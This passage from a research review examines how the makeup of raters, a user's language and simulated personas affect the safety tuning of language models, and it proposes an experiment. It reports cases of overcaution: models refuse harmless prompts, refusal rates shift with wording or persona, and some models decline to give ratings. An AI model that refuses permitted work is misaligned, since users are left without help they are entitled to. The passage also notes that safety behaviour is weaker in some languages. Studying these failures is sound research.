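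The team fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' new responses. On average, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046. These differences are statistically significant but small compared with the effects of some technical choices. The table shows how much each way of preparing the ratings reduced toxicity from its level before fine-tuning.

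| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, on a five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | 0.225 |
| Every rating, reduced to yes or no | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each response | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a safety signal and that inclusive training improves safety. But keeping every rating also leaves more training records, while requiring full agreement leaves only about 15% of the responses. Averaging worked much better than using one person's rating, although both give one record per response, so the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. But averaging would help even if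 all the disagreement were noise, because errors partly cancel.

The choice of training algorithm mattered more. When the team trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, reduced it by 0.020.

This study shows that the people who provide feedback can influence a model's behavior. It doesn't show that the resulting models suit those people better, because the groups never judged the models. Instead, GPT-4o-mini rated them all by one standard. Its ratings agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but men in the study might prefer a model that it rated as more toxic. The team also didn't train models on simulated versions of the same groups, so the results can't show whether a simulation would have predicted these effects.

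### Do safety-tuned models suit different groups?

Ali and colleagues studied responses rather than refusals. To test safety fine-tuning, researchers have to establish which requests different people consider harmful, how models treat those requests, and whether people think that treatment is right. Most recent studies cover only one or two of these.

#### What people consider harmful

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers favored borderline prompts, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the traits could interact.

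After seeing 100 of a person's ratings, GPT-4.1 predicted the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points, compared with 25 when it had seen only average ratings. WildGuard, a specialized safety filter, had an error of 36, not much better than the 39 from random numbers, but it outputs the probability that a prompt is unsafe rather than a degree of harm. Two Claude models refused to give 11% and 15% of the ratings, which would be a problem for anyone using them as simulated annotators.

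These results suggest that a single safety threshold won't match everyone's judgments. They don't show when a model should refuse, because participants rated the prompts and never saw a response. Someone might find the self-harm question worrying and still want the model to answer it carefully.

*Whose View of Safety?* introduced Google's DIVE dataset, in which 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity judged 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts. Between 20 and 30 of these groups rated each image. Differences between broad groups were small on average. For example, a Black rater had a 57% chance of finding an image more harmful than a white rater would, where 50% means no difference. Even so, when 450 images chosen for possible bias were judged by simulated panels of five, the all-South Asian, all-Latino and all-Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images that panels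 of everyone else would usually pass.

Two automated safety filters and a panel of trained policy raters also missed many images that the wider group of raters considered harmful, particularly those involving bias. This is evidence that existing safety standards overlook some harms. The size of the problem is less certain because the team used the higher of each rater's two scores (harm to themselves and harm to others), which makes the raters look stricter. The researchers also didn't know the policy raters' demographics, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of background.

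DIVE also tests simulated raters. A small Gemma model's ratings correlated only 0.02 with people's when it had no profile to imitate, and 0.23 when it received the raters' age, gender and ethnicity. The profiles helped, but a correlation of 0.23 is too weak for the model to replace the raters. The correlations were similar for every group. The researchers didn't test whether a wrong profile would have helped as much.

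Safety ratings also vary by country. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* grouped countries into cultural zones by their answers to the World Values Survey. In six of eight safety datasets, knowing a rater's zone improved predictions beyond what age, gender and, where available, ethnicity provided. The study estimates that about 10% of items would pass as safe without enough raters from the cultures that object to them. Language models weren't reliable substitutes for those raters, but fine-tuned ones could help find the items on which cultures disagree. All of this evidence concerns how people rate content, so we can't tell from it how well a model's refusals suit them.

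#### How refusals vary between languages

Safety-tuned models can respond very differently to the same request in another language. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open-weight models on 100 prompts in English and Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused all of them in English and 7% in Somali. Gemma 2 9B had the smallest gap, refusing 100% in English and 60% in Somali.

Conversely, in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 harmless sentence-completion prompts in English and none in Swahili. It refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person". The study suggests that certain English words trigger the refusals, regardless of what the request means. A Gemini model refused none of the prompts in either language.

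Automated tests can exaggerate such gaps. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that refusals in Farsi often began with an explanation or offered a legal alternative, and that the automated judge missed refusals unless they came at the start. The researchers suggest that an outright refusal might seem impolite to Farsi speakers. If so, the judge could be scoring a style of refusal that suits Farsi speakers as a safety failure.

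These tests reveal inconsistent safety training, and refusing a harmless prompt is a failure whatever a group prefers. For disputed requests, the tests can't show which language gets better treatment. Nobody asked Somali speakers which prompts a model should refuse, and people who speak the same language may disagree.

#### Tests that simulate the user

Other researchers vary the user instead of the language. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models' false refusals varied with the demographic persona in the prompt. In one task, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which should not depend on the persona. The experiment can therefore expose unequal treatment without data on what any group wants. However, it detected refusals by openings such as "I cannot", so it would miss indirect ones.

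*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) introduces a larger test, with 43,050 prompts in 14 safety domains. The paper warns that language models used as judges inherit biases from narrow human data, but it also uses language models to stand in for raters from different demographic groups. A high score could therefore mean that the models make the same mistakes about what a group considers safe.

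Research on refusals is often limited to one country. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how safety guardrails affect users' perceptions, attached two possible motivations to each of 280 queries and had 672 people check them. This design is sensible because a question about poisons may come from a novelist or from someone who plans to poison a person. But all the annotators were in the United States, so their answers can't show whether people elsewhere would infer the same motives from a request.

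### Is it enough to rank methods or expose failures?

Defenders of simulation can accept most of these criticisms and still argue, as PersonalLLM and MatrAIx do, that an imperfect simulation can identify better methods or expose failures. Dong and colleagues cite Balog and Zhai (2025) for a similar view.

The evidence partly supports the claim about ranking. FedGD and FedAvg were the top two methods in both of Kim and colleagues' simulations and with the real annotators, and Dong and colleagues' best method led everywhere. A researcher who used a simulation to choose two or three methods for a human trial would have chosen well. The lower rankings were less stable. The winners' advantage over simpler methods was also much smaller with real people, so simulated results are a poor basis for deciding whether to adopt a complicated method.

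These results are also weak evidence about which methods work best for groups that disagree about safety. The Reddit annotators judged only summaries, and in the simulation each group's taste is a simple rule about style. A method that quickly learns that someone likes jokes may not learn that the same person wants frank answers about drugs but cautious ones about self-harm.

The case for using simulated groups to expose failures is stronger. The simulation showed that a shared model can raise its average by moving further from a minority's preferences, and the margins show why fine-tuning then fails to help. A developer can look for that mechanism in a real system. Persona prompts exposed false refusals, which a researcher can confirm by reading the refusals.

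Finding no problems in a simulation is much weaker evidence than finding one. The small Gemma model in the DIVE experiment predicted real raters' judgments poorly, so a panel of such models could easily approve an image that South Asian raters would object to. Simulations can also produce false alarms, and the drop in safety scores may have been one for users like the Reddit annotators.

### A paired experiment

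To isolate the effect of simulating people, researchers would have to change only the source of the judgments. They could recruit 40 people from each of four groups that appeared to disagree about safety in earlier studies. Everyone would judge the same 500 pairs of responses, with some pairs repeated to measure consistency. The responses would include direct refusals, partial answers and full answers to both ordinary and disputed requests.

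Each participant would have several simulated counterparts that judge the same pairs. One would be a language model given the participant's profile, and another would be a weighted mixture of reward models. A third would be assigned real choices drawn at random from all participants, with refusals and answers in the same proportions as in the participant's own choices. Comparing this third counterpart with the participant would test whether uneven label proportions can stand in for a person's preferences.

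The researchers would use the same methods to train models on the real participants' choices and on each simulated population's choices. They would use the same base model, split of pairs into training and test sets, and numbers of fine-tuning steps, and repeat every run with several random seeds. They would then test all the models, including those trained on simulated choices, on the real participants' held-out choices.

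With 100 test pairs per person, each group would provide 4,000 comparisons, about enough to detect a 2-point difference between two methods that disagree on a fifth of the pairs. Differences between people would raise the number needed somewhat. At a minute per judgment and PRISM's rate of £9 an hour, the 80,000 judgments would cost about £12,000 before fees.

A second stage would test safety fine-tuning. The researchers would train two copies of one language model that differ only in their safety examples, and both would answer new prompts in the participants' languages. Participants would choose between the responses without knowing which copy produced each one, and would say whether each refusal was appropriate. Their simulated counterparts would choose between the same responses. The researchers could then see whether safety training helps some groups and frustrates others, and whether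 the simulation predicted which groups.

Before collecting data, the researchers should state what would count as success. For ranking methods, simulated and real choices should lead to the same best method, both overall and for the worst-served group. For measuring benefits, the simulation should also predict the size of the improvement. If FedBiscuit again beat pooled training with simulated choices but lost to it with real ones, the simulated preferences would be the cause, because the pairs, the amounts of data and the fine-tuning would be identical. If the reversal disappeared, the difference in tasks or training steps would better explain Kim and colleagues' result.
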